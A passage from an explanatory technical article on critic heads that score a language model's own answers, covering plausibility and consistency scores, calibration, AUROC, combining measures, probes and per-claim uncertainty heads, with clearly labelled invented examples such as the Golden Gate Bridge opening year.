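# Critic heads that score a model's own answers: designing, training and testing self-verification

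## What a critic head is and what it has to do

A critic head is a small component, attached to a language model, that outputs a number estimating how good the model's answer is. It is usually used to catch mistakes. A system can show the answers that score well and withhold the rest, regenerate them, or pass them to a person. Critic heads are one form of self-verification, in which the model that produced an answer also judges it.

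The model that answers a question is the generator, and each answer it proposes, with or without its reasoning, is a candidate. For example, a generator asked what year the Golden Gate Bridge opened might answer "1937" on most attempts and "1933" on some. The bridge opened in 1937, but construction began in 1933, so "1933" is the kind of error a reader would miss without looking up the date.

A critic is anything that judges a candidate answer: a person, a second model, or the generator itself. Many papers call it a "verifier", which suggests more certainty than a learned score can provide. In the bridge example, the critic has to score 1937 far enough above 1933 that a system can accept the first and reject the second. Looking up the date in an encyclopedia would settle the question. This is a reference check, meaning a test that relies on something outside the model. Other reference checks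 include comparing the answer with a known one, running a program, or using a formal proof checker. A critic head is worth using where no reference check is available when the model answers.

### What the head attaches to

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in a text the network computes a long list of numbers, its internal state at that position, and successive layers revise the list in the light of the tokens that came before. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, set out the last step, which for a single position comes to this:

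probabilities of the next token = softmax(*h* · *W*)

Here *h* is the internal state after the last layer at the latest position. *W* is a grid of learned weights with one column for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The generator picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation. After "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in", the distribution might put 0.6 on "1937" and 0.2 on "1933". These figures are invented, and the example treats each year as a single token for simplicity.

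The step from *h* to the token probabilities is itself a head, in the engineer's sense of a small output layer on top of a large network. A critic head is another one. In its simplest form it computes

*s* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The engineer runs the question and the candidate through the network, takes *h* at the candidate's last token and reads off *s*. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, whose internal state Xiao and Zhu list as 4,096 numbers wide, such a head adds 4,097 learned numbers to the seven billion already there. It also costs almost nothing to run, because the network computes *h* in the course of generating anyway.

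A critic head can also work without new weights. The engineer gives the model the question and the candidate answer, adds "Is this answer correct?", and uses the probability that the next token is "Yes" as the score. A written critic, which papers call a generative verifier, writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

A critic head takes little compute because it reads the model's own internal state, but this is also a reason to doubt its scores. If training has led the model to associate the bridge's opening strongly with 1933, that association shapes both the internal state and the answer, and the head has little other information with which to judge the answer.

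### Where the idea came from

The critic predates language models and comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards and failures. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) built a system that learned to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The only feedback was a failure signal when the pole tipped past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of its track, possibly long after the push that caused the failure. They therefore split the learner into two elements. One chose the pushes, and the other, the adaptive critic, used the failure signals to learn to evaluate the situation at each moment, which gave the first element feedback before the pole fell. Researchers now call this arrangement actor-critic. The number the critic learns is a value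 estimate, which is the reward to expect from the present situation onwards.

Text generation has the same structure. The situation is the text so far, and the reward comes at the end, when the answer is found to be right or wrong. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to judge sampled solutions to school maths problems and described its running score, one number per token, as a value function. By September 2026 critics were standard. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) list them with retrieval and tool use among the external resources on which a model can spend extra computation while answering. A critic head doesn't quite fit that list, because it is part of the model.

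A critic head in a deployed system usually receives no failure signals, so it has to rely on what it learned from labelled examples before deployment. The 1983 cart-and-pole critic, by contrast, kept receiving failure signals for as long as the cart ran.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

The case for self-verification rests on the hope, stated by Cobbe and colleagues, that judging a solution is generally easier than producing one. If so, a model could catch errors in its own answers that it could not have avoided while writing them.

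*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives a reason to hope that checking answers is easier than generating them. A generator has to find a solution in a vast space of possibilities, while a critic only has to look at the one in front of it. Any critic can be turned into a generator by proposing candidates and testing each in turn, so the two tasks differ in the computation needed for the search. Whether a clever method can always avoid that computation is the open P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

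Finding a root of *x*³ − 4*x*² + *x* + 6 = 0 takes some factoring or guessing, but checking a candidate takes one line of arithmetic. Substituting *x* = 3 gives 27 − 36 + 3 + 6 = 0, so 3 is a root, while *x* = 4 gives 64 − 64 + 4 + 6 = 10, so 4 is not. The substitution doesn't use the steps that led to the candidate, so a mistake in those steps can't carry over into the check.

Many tasks are not easier to check than to do. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Sudoku as an example of easy checking, but notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

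An easy check also doesn't help a model that cannot carry it out. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the generation-verification gap, which is the gain in accuracy from filtering or reweighting a model's answers by its own scores. On 288 small Sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 solved about 9% unaided, and filtering by its own scores added 17 percentage points. The three smaller versions gained almost nothing. The researchers suspected that most models' training data included worked checks of maths problems but few checks of Sudoku grids. Those models are now old, so the existence of a threshold matters more than where it lay in 2024.

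The model can't check the bridge answer, 1933, by substituting it into anything. To reject it, the model has to know when the bridge opened, the same knowledge it needed to answer the question. Song and colleagues expected self-verification to fail on such questions for this reason, and it did on 3,610 trivia questions. The gain stayed below one percentage point at every size of Qwen-2, even though the largest version answered 41% of the questions correctly, which left many errors to filter out.

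*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that models could recognise a new fact before they could produce it. The researchers taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a non-existent disease, and tested them after each pass through the training sentences. Large commercial models also recognise some facts that they can't reliably produce. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right one about half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Where there was too little training data, models could neither recognise nor produce the facts. However, recognition didn't always keep up with changes. After the researchers replaced a fact with an updated version, models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one.

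So a model may sometimes recognise 1937 as the bridge's opening year even when it cannot reliably recall it. But the wrong basketball scores were ones the researchers had altered, and Davidson and colleagues note that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". A critic head has to judge the generator's own wrong answers, which the network produced because it gave them a high probability. Rejecting 1812 is therefore poor evidence that the model will reject 1933. This probably explains part of the gap between the two results, though the models and methods also differ.

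The advantage can also disappear when the task is reading a medical scan. Suppose a generator reports a shadow on the left lung when the shadow is on the right. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such questions with equations, because the candidate answer supplies a hypothesis but not necessarily the visual evidence to test it. The critic may have to find the shadow in the image again, using the same network that misplaced it, and with a plausible answer already in its input.

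Preparation can make answers easier to check. The essay on asymmetry notes that an answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to check, and that good test cases do the same for a program. But someone has to write the key or the tests first, and a system that uses them is running a reference check rather than relying on the model's own judgement.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A critic head scores a candidate answer, and the system accepts the answer if the score is at or above a chosen threshold and rejects it if the score is below. Since the answer is either right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for an invented case in which a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right.

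| | Candidate is right | Candidate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepts | 630 (true acceptance) | 120 (false acceptance) |
| Critic rejects | 70 (false rejection) | 180 (true rejection) |
| Total | 700 | 300 |

The true acceptance rate is the share of right candidates that the critic accepts, here 630 of 700, or 90%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, here 120 of 300, or 40%. Many papers call the false acceptance rate the false positive rate.

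Users see neither rate. They see the answers that got through, and want to know how many of those are right. Write *p* for the generator's accuracy, *T* for the true acceptance rate and *F* for the false acceptance rate. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

In the table, the critic passes 750 answers, 630 right and 120 wrong, for an accuracy of 84%. Without a critic, accuracy would be 70%. The critic therefore raises accuracy by 14 percentage points, but it withholds 250 answers, 70 of which were right.

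Suppose instead that the critic still accepts 90% of right answers but also accepts 71% of wrong ones, the average Jin and colleagues measured for six models judging their own readings of medical images. It now accepts 630 right answers and 213 wrong ones, so about 75% of the 843 answers it accepts are right. The gain over having no critic shrinks from fourteen points to about five, and almost half of the 157 answers it withholds are correct.

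The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted answer is right are the odds before the verdict multiplied by *T*/*F*. A critic that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate multiplies the odds by one, so its verdicts provide no information, however confident its scores look. The generator's accuracy matters just as much. If the first critic, which accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, checks 1,000 answers from a generator that is right only 30% of the time, it accepts 270 right answers and 280 wrong ones. More than half of the answers the user sees are then wrong, even though the critic's two rates haven't changed.

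Both rates depend on the threshold. Raising it reduces false acceptances but also rejects some right answers, so a single pair of rates describes the critic at only one threshold. To compare critics across all thresholds, researchers commonly use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots *T* against *F* as the threshold changes). AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right candidate scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three right candidates score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The right candidate scores higher in five of the six right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

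AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in that example were halved, AUROC would stay at 0.83, although a candidate that scored 0.8 would now score 0.4. In a calibrated critic, a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right, but a critic can rank well without being calibrated.

### The decisions a builder faces

The builder of a critic head for questions like the one about the bridge first has to decide what the score should measure. It could measure how typical an answer sounds, how well it agrees with the model's other answers, or how likely it is to be correct, and 1933 may score well on the first two. The builder then has to choose whether to compute the score from token probabilities, the internal state or a separate model. The critic also needs labelled examples, so the builder has to decide who or what establishes that 1933 is wrong, and whether the examples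 come from the current version of the generator or an older one. With more computation available, the builder may prefer a written critic, which has to name a fault before it gives its verdict.

A trained score still needs calibration before it can be read as a probability. It also needs testing on errors the generator actually makes, because an average over easy errors can hide a blind spot, a set of the generator's errors that the critic reliably accepts. If the test finds one, the builder has to identify its cause before deciding whether to use the critic's verdicts to choose among candidates, trigger another attempt, guide a revision, or select data for retraining the generator. Each use spreads a false acceptance differently. The builder can then use extra resources to make verification more independent, through different evidence, a different model or a reference check, and finally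 has to decide which answers can be released based on the score alone.

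## Choosing what to score: plausibility, consistency and the probability of being correct

A critic head could measure an answer's plausibility, its consistency or its probability of being correct. Users care most about the probability of being correct, but the critic head has to learn to estimate it from answers that someone has marked. A builder can measure plausibility (how typical an answer is) and consistency (how stable it is) without knowing any correct answers.

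### Plausibility

A plausibility score measures how likely the generator finds a candidate's wording. It is the average logarithm of the token probabilities:

plausibility = (1/*L*) · Σ log *p*(token | question, earlier tokens)

Here *L* is the number of tokens. Taking the exponential of the average gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, a number between 0 and 1. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) uses this form in its toolkit of confidence scores. Suppose a generator strongly associates the Golden Gate Bridge with 1933 and writes the year as two tokens, "19" with probability 0.98 and "33" with probability 0.71. The plausibility of "1933" is then √(0.98 × 0.71), or about 0.83.

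Averaging corrects for length. Without it, a ten-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 scores 0.35, while a two-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.7 scores 0.49. The shorter answer scores higher even though each of its tokens is less probable. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that raw probabilities strongly favoured short category labels, often with near certainty.

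*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) warns that averaging can introduce a new length bias. In multiple-choice tests of models that read images, *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that averaging helped when the shorter option was correct and hurt when the longer one was, so average gains were small or negative. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) reasonably recommends raw probabilities for short answers and averaged ones for long answers, where the raw numbers become very small.

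An average can also hide the one token that matters. If a ten-token sentence about the bridge has nine tokens with probability 0.99 and a year with probability 0.2, its plausibility is still 0.84. Using the lowest token probability instead gives 0.2. Bouchard and Chauhan found that this minimum worked well on open factual questions but ranked near the bottom of the scores they tested on school maths.

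Adjusting for length does not remove the bias towards common wording. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, give the example of naming a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct, but a generator will assign the first a far higher probability because people say it more often. Familiar falsehoods score higher for the same reason. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, scored answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. For Google's PaLM 2, the total log-probability had an AUROC of 0.40, so wrong answers tended to score above right ones. Averaging over tokens raised the AUROC only to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

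### Consistency

A consistency score measures how well a candidate answer agrees with its own steps, the model's other answers, or the conditions stated in the question.

To measure a candidate answer's agreement with other answers, the engineer asks the model the same question several times with random sampling and calculates the share of answers that match the candidate. Grouping answers by meaning works better than exact matching, which would treat "1933" and "It opened in 1933" as a disagreement. Two answers go into the same group if a second model, trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another, judges that each implies the other. The agreement score is the share of samples in the candidate's group.

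Entropy summarises how widely the answers spread over the groups. If group *g* holds a share *q* of the samples, then

entropy = −Σ *q* · log *q*

Bouchard and Chauhan rescale the entropy to 1 − entropy / log *n*, where *n* is the number of answers, so that full agreement gives 1 and *n* different answers give 0. Ten answers that split into groups of seven, two and one have an entropy of 0.80 and a rescaled score of 0.65. All ten answers receive the same score, whichever group they belong to, so entropy can help a system decide whether to answer but not which answer to choose.

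For very short answers, agreement mostly repeats plausibility, because repeatedly sampling an answer with only one possible wording just estimates its probability. The probability of "1933" is 0.98 × 0.71, or about 0.70, so about seven samples in ten will be "1933". Agreement adds information when one meaning has many wordings, because grouping them adds up their probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) combined the two signals for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and the best combination beat each signal alone on six of seven tasks. The exception was MMLU, a multiple-choice test where each option has one wording.

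A critic can also look for contradictions inside a single candidate. *S^3* (Bilal, Mohsin et al., 2026) uses a program that picks out simple equations from a worked solution and computes the share that hold. "12 × 4 = 50, then 50 + 7 = 57" scores 0.5, because the first equation is false and the second is true. A solution without equations also gets 0.5, as a neutral default. The program can't detect a wrong substitution or a misread question, or parse an expression with brackets. Finding a contradiction in prose, such as "Construction began in 1933 and took four years, so the bridge opened in 1933", requires a language model.

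Stated constraints are often the easiest part of an answer to check. One of Rodriguez and colleagues' prompts asks for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets, which a few lines of code can count, but an email can pass that check and still be bad. In Sudoku, however, any grid that keeps the given clues and satisfies all 27 row, column and box rules is a solution, so checking the constraints is enough to establish whether the answer is correct.

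### Whether the model endorses its own answer

A model can also disagree with itself when it changes roles. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) used this example to introduce generator-validator consistency, where the validator is the same model acting as critic. The simplest measure is the probability of "Yes", the score from the previous section that needs no new weights. On TruthfulQA, Ren and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.74 for this score with PaLM 2, against 0.40 for total log-probability. With GPT-3, this score's AUROC was only 0.48, so the improvement depended heavily on the model.

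A model that always answers "Yes" when checking its own answers would look perfectly consistent. Li and colleagues prevented this in some tasks by randomly prompting the generator for either a correct or a deliberately wrong answer, then checking whether the verdict matched the request. In other tasks, the model had to pick its own output from two options in random order. GPT-4 was consistent in 76% of cases and Alpaca-30B, an open model, in 60%.

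They then fine-tuned Alpaca on the pairs in which the answer and verdict agreed, without using correctness labels. Consistency rose to 94% after three rounds. Their abstract reports average gains of 16% in the quality of Alpaca's answers and 6.3% in the accuracy of its verdicts, but the body reports 14% and 8.5%.

The gains depended on the task. In arithmetic, filtering raised the share of Alpaca's answers that were right from 66% to 83%. On trivia questions, it raised the average word overlap with the right answer only from 0.39 to 0.41, and fine-tuning hardly improved the generator. Song and colleagues also found little gain from self-verification on trivia questions. Li and colleagues point out that a model can be consistent while both its answer and its verdict are wrong.

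Later work replaced yes-or-no agreement with a comparison of scores. *RankAlign* (2025) trained a model so that its verdict scores ranked answers in the same order as its generation probabilities. But the two orders shouldn't match exactly, because a good critic gives "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" equally high scores, while a generator divides its probability between them according to how often people use each term.

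Rodriguez and colleagues derived a correction by imagining an ideal agent. Asked for a right answer, it never gives one it believes wrong, and asked for a wrong answer, it never gives one it believes right. Let *V* be the probability the agent assigns to an answer being correct. Its chance of giving that answer when asked for a right one is *V* times its habit of choosing those words when it believes them. When asked for a wrong one, the chance is (1 − *V*) times its habit of choosing those words when it disbelieves them. Dividing the first by the second and rearranging gives

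*V* / (1 − *V*) = (*p*<sub>right</sub> / *p*<sub>wrong</sub>) · *r*

where *r* is the habit when disbelieving divided by the habit when believing. If a phrase is equally common in both cases, *r* is 1 and drops out. The researchers assume this, and acknowledge that they can't measure *r* in a real model.

Some invented numbers show the effect on the heart question:

| Answer | Probability when asked for a right answer | Probability when asked for a wrong answer | Ratio |
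|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.60 | 0.012 | 50 |
| Myocardial infarction | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 |
| Stroke | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.2 |

The raw probability ranks the wrong answer, stroke, above myocardial infarction. The ratio puts the two correct answers level and far above it.

A version that needs less compute divides by the answer's probability without the question. On instruction-following prompts, this raised the AUROC of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2's generation score from 0.58 to 0.81 before any training, while dividing by the probability under a request for a wrong answer raised it only to 0.65. On a coding task with a larger Gemma model, both versions improved AUROC, but dividing by the probability without the question lowered the correlation between generation scores and verdicts from 0.34 to 0.22.

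Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models so that the corrected score ranked answers in the same order as the models' own verdicts, with some labelled examples mixed in. Their method was best or tied for best in five of six combinations of task and model. In the sixth, coding with Qwen 3.5, ordinary fine-tuning on labelled answers reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.89 for their method. The tests used fixed sets of answers, many of them written by other models, and the researchers did not show that the answers a model would give first had improved.

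The correction also does not help in the bridge example, because *V* is the agent's own belief. A model that believes the bridge opened in 1933 will give that year when asked for a right answer and avoid it when asked for a wrong one, so the corrected score for 1933 goes up.

### The probability of being correct

Engineers sometimes call a component that outputs a probability of correctness a calibration head, but calibration is a property of scores over a whole set of answers. If a critic gives the wrong answer "1933" a score of 0.8, the critic may be bad, or this may be one of the wrong answers expected at that score. To find out which, the builder has to check how often answers with that score are right. Training can improve calibration but never guarantee it for a new set of answers.

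A useful critic has to be calibrated and also separate right answers from wrong ones. If a generator gets 70% of its answers right, a critic that gives every answer 0.7 is perfectly calibrated on them, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

A preference among candidates isn't a probability of correctness either, because the model has to pick one even if all of them are wrong. When Ren and colleagues asked PaLM 2 to choose the best of its own sampled answers, its score for the chosen answer had an AUROC of 0.53. AUROC rose to 0.73 when they added "None of the above" to the options and scored the answer higher the less likely the model was to choose that option.

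### One question, three scores

Suppose the generator with the strong link to 1933 answers the bridge question ten times. It gives 1933 seven times, 1937 twice and 1936 once. Suppose also that a critic head has been trained on marked answers to similar questions. All the numbers here are invented.

| Answer | Samples | Plausibility | Agreement | Probability of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
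| 1933 (wrong) | 7 | 0.83 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| 1937 (right) | 2 | 0.44 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 1936 (wrong) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for each score, the answer 1933 passes on plausibility and agreement but fails on the probability of being correct, which is 0.45. That estimate comes from 200 marked answers about when a structure opened, all with plausibility and agreement close to those of 1933. Only 90 were right, because this generator often gives the year construction began, a tendency that neither of the other scores reflects.

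The result depends on the head recognising the type of question. Suppose that 75% of all trivia answers with similar plausibility and agreement were right. A head that couldn't tell questions about opening dates from other trivia would give 1933 a score of 0.75, and would be just as well calibrated over trivia as a whole. Even a head that could tell them apart scores 1933 above 1937, so the system could use its scores to withhold 1933 but not to replace it with 1937, the correct answer.

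Agreement on a wrong answer can also be higher than seven out of ten. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer whose meaning the model repeats in all 15 further samples. Agreement is then 1 and entropy is 0, the same as for a fact the model knows well.

### Combining the scores

The simplest way to combine scores is a weighted sum with weights set by hand. Bilal and colleagues use one to steer a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked text and fills it in over many steps. For school maths, their score gives 0.25 to correct arithmetic, 0.25 to a final answer that appears earlier in the working, 0.20 to the layout of a proper solution, 0.20 to text that isn't repetitive or too short, and 0.10 to average token probability. For Sudoku, 0.80 goes to following the puzzle's rules. For multiple-choice questions, 0.45 goes to a term that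 rewards a clear choice of letter, words such as "because" and a minimum length, none of which is much evidence that the letter is right.

The full search raised accuracy on a set of competition maths problems from 25.6% to 30.2%. When the researchers used only the score to choose among eight finished answers, accuracy on those problems was 26.4%, compared with 28.2% for a majority vote. Choosing by score did not beat the majority vote on any of their four benchmarks.

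A weighted sum has a more basic weakness, which is that strength on one measure can pay for failure on another. Suppose the generator now shows its reasoning for the bridge, and the 1933 answer includes the contradiction about four years of construction. Give plausibility a weight of 0.5, agreement 0.3 and freedom from contradiction 0.2, and keep the plausibility and agreement scores from the table:

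1933: 0.5 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.625

1937: 0.5 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.48

The answer that contradicts itself wins easily and passes a threshold of 0.6. When the weights sum to one, a candidate that fails one measure completely can still score one minus that measure's weight. A threshold of 0.6 is therefore sure to reject every contradiction only if contradiction has a weight above 0.4. In Bilal and colleagues' score for school maths, a solution in which every checked equation is false can still reach 0.75.

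A builder can fit the weights to labelled answers instead of guessing them. The usual method is logistic regression, which puts a weighted sum of the scores through the σ function from the previous section and adjusts the weights until the outputs best match the labels. Dixit and Pandey (2026), in *R2VC*, do this in a system that checks claims against Wikipedia. A separate model compares each claim with the retrieved passages, and a hand-weighted sum of the results gives a score that they say is not a calibrated probability. They therefore fit a logistic regression on 10,000 labelled examples, using that score, average token log-probability, agreement among candidates and four other features. Without this step, accuracy on the FEVER fact-checking benchmark fell from 84.7% to 77.5%. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for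 wrong), nearly doubled from 0.083 to 0.161.

Fitting a combination of scores to graded answers doesn't always help. Bouchard and Chauhan tuned a weighted average on graded answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, and it ranked first or second by AUROC on four of six benchmarks. When they tried logistic regression instead, most of the individual scores beat it. Logistic regression also relies on a weighted sum, so high plausibility can outweigh a contradiction unless training on the labels gives contradiction a large enough weight.

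Separate thresholds avoid this because a candidate has to pass every one. Dixit and Pandey's system answers "Uncertain" unless the hand-weighted score reaches 0.55 and the fitted probability reaches 0.60. With a threshold on contradictions, the 1933 answer would fail however plausible it was. But separate thresholds also reject more right answers. If three checks each accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent, together they accept 73% of right answers and 6% of wrong ones. If all three accept the same wrong answers, the false acceptance rate stays at 40%. Plausibility and agreement are likely to be close to the second case, since a false claim that the model has learned well passes both checks.

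### Testing whether a measure adds information

Before adding another measure, a builder should check that it separates right answers from wrong ones when the existing measures give them similar scores. Suppose 200 labelled answers have plausibility between 0.8 and 0.9 and agreement of seven in ten, and 128 of them (64%) are right. A contradiction check finds contradictions in 40 of them, of which only 8 (20%) are right, while 120 of the other 160 (75%) are right. The check has separated answers that plausibility and agreement could not. If about 64% of each group had been right, it would have added nothing for these answers, even if it had a good AUROC by itself.

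With several measures, such groups soon become too small to give reliable counts. The builder can instead fit the combined score with and without the new measure, then compare AUROC and Brier score on labelled answers not used in either fit. This comparison needs repeating for each type of task, because agreement may add nothing on one-word answers but a lot on summaries, and an arithmetic check gives the same neutral score to every answer without equations.

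## Choosing where the score comes from

A critic can estimate the probability that an answer is correct from numbers the generator computed while answering, from a second reading of the finished answer, from a written critique of it, or from other candidate answers. These methods differ in speed mainly because a language model can process all the tokens of an existing text in one pass but has to write new text one token at a time. Reusing the generator's numbers takes almost no extra time, rereading the answer takes one pass, and writing a critique can take longer than writing the answer did.

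### A scalar head

A scalar head outputs a single number at each position in the text. Cobbe and colleagues built theirs in 2021, for GPT-3 models, by reserving one token in the vocabulary for the critic. The raw score that a token gets before softmax is called a logit. The critic's score is the reserved token's logit *z*, rescaled:

*s* = *g* · *z* + *b*

This adds only two parameters, the gain *g* and the bias *b*. Since *z* is the internal state *h* multiplied by the reserved token's column of *W*, this is the simple head from the first section with its weights stored in the output layer. The other logits still predict text, so one network can both generate answers and score them.

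The researchers sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school maths problems and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They trained the critic on the sum of two losses, the squared error of its score and the usual loss for predicting the next token. The critic was worse at choosing solutions when it was trained without the next-token loss.

At every token, the running score was trained to predict whether the solution would end with the right answer. A version that scored only finished solutions learned faster at first, then overfitted and fell behind. Adding dropout, which randomly switched off 20% of the network's signals during training, brought that version to a level similar to the running score's.

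Scoring every token also lets a reader see roughly where a solution went wrong, though not why. In one hand-picked solution, the score starts high and falls, and the critic classifies the solution as wrong after a line that gives the total spent as $64 instead of $88.

With the critic choosing the best of 100 solutions, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer. The gain was reported as equivalent to a 30-fold increase in model size, although the smaller model had 100 attempts. Both models needed a calculator for arithmetic, so the size of the gain is now mostly of historical interest.

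Other results from the same experiments matter more for design. The critic didn't help when there were few training problems. Accuracy rose as the critic chose from more solutions, up to 400, and then fell, probably because larger pools contained more wrong solutions that the critic scored highly. A large generator with a small critic did much better than a small generator with a large critic. The researchers took this as a sign that the critic often relied on coarse clues.

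Last-token self-rewarding, which the next section covers, also takes its score from one token's probability. It uses the generator's own network, while Cobbe and colleagues' critic was a separate network that had to process every candidate again.

### A probe on a frozen model

A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal state of a model whose weights stay fixed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on six open reasoning models. These models write a long chain of reasoning before their final answer, and often reach several intermediate answers.

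The researchers split each chain wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new attempt. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer each stretch reached and compared it with the known answer. The probe learned to predict whether the answer was right from the last layer's internal state at the end of the stretch. Each training set came from at most 1,000 problems. The researchers allowed the probe a small extra layer, but 15 of the 24 probes they selected had none, so a weighted sum of the internal state was often enough.

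Accuracy ranged from 62% to 91% across models and tasks, but when most answers are right, a critic can reach high accuracy even if it rarely rejects wrong ones. The probe for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, was 83% accurate on school maths. It accepted 99% of right answers, but its other published figures imply that it also accepted nearly all the wrong ones. The probe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 accepted 88% of right answers to competition maths problems. It was 80% accurate, and 84% of the answers it accepted were right, so it must have accepted roughly 40% of wrong answers.

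AUROC for the same Llama model was 0.80 to 0.84 on three sets of maths problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The researchers also report an expected calibration error (the average gap between the scores and the share of answers that are right) below 0.1, but the 24 values in their table range from 0.01 to 0.14, and three are above 0.1.

Ranking carried over to new problems better than calibration did. A probe trained on the competition problems and tested on AIME, a harder competition, had an AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.28. A probe trained on AIME itself had an AUROC of 0.80 and a calibration error of 0.10. A probe moved to harder questions can therefore keep much of its ability to rank answers while its scores are badly wrong as probabilities.

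The probe could also predict correctness before the answer appeared. A tenth of the way through a stretch of reasoning, its accuracy was already within 14 points of its 79% peak. Its predictions may therefore partly reflect how hard the problem is, a possibility discussed in a later section.

Zhang and colleagues used the probe to stop the Llama model once an intermediate answer scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used 24% fewer tokens, and accuracy on competition maths was 88.2%, against 88.6% without stopping. A threshold of 0.9 kept accuracy at 88.6% and saved 19% of tokens. For the same number of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was clearly worse, with about 82.5% accuracy against 87.4% with the probe. The researchers tested stopping on only one model and one set of problems.

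### An uncertainty head for single claims

A biography can contain dozens of claims, and a reader can't tell from a single score for the whole text which ones to doubt. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, built a head that scores each claim separately. Its input is the generator's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier token. A model computes many sets of these weights in parallel, each in a unit that is also called a head, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model has 1,024 of these units.

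For each token, the uncertainty head takes as input the token's attention to the few tokens before it and the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at that position. A small transformer processes these numbers for the whole text, with the claim's tokens marked. The head then averages the results over the marked tokens and outputs a probability that the claim is false. In the paper's illustration, which uses a sentence about Madonna, the false claim "20 Grammy Awards" gets 0.91 and "a Golden Globe" gets 0.31.

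To train the uncertainty head for Mistral, the researchers had the model write 3,300 biographies, and GPT-4o split them into about 68,000 claims and labelled each one. Labelling cost about $100. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when most flagged claims are false and few false claims go unflagged. On new biographies, the uncertainty head scored 0.66, compared with 0.50 for the best method without training and 0.29 for random flagging.

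The head also worked on subjects it had not been trained on. On books it scored 0.40, against 0.17 for the best untrained method. But it did slightly worse than using the claim's probability on a set of medical questions, and only slightly better on TruthfulQA.

Attention was a better input than the internal state. On held-out biographies, a head that read only internal states scored 0.58, while one that read attention and token probabilities scored 0.64. The researchers attribute the lower score to overfitting, because internal states carry a lot of information about the subject of the text. This is consistent with the results for probes on maths, which also lost much of their calibration when the problems changed.

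The head added 4.9% to the time needed to generate and score the text, and took 40 megabytes of memory. This excludes the work of splitting the text into claims, which Shelmanov and colleagues expect a small model could do with little compute. They also acknowledge that such heads can't help where training has taught a model misinformation, because the model is confident in its false answers.

### The probability of "True"

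A builder without labelled answers can ask the generator whether the candidate is correct, as in the first section, but with "True" or "False" as the reply. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, gives the score as

*s* = σ(ℓ<sub>True</sub> − ℓ<sub>False</sub>)

where ℓ<sub>True</sub> combines the logits of all the ways to write "True" as one token, such as "TRUE" or "True" with a space in front:

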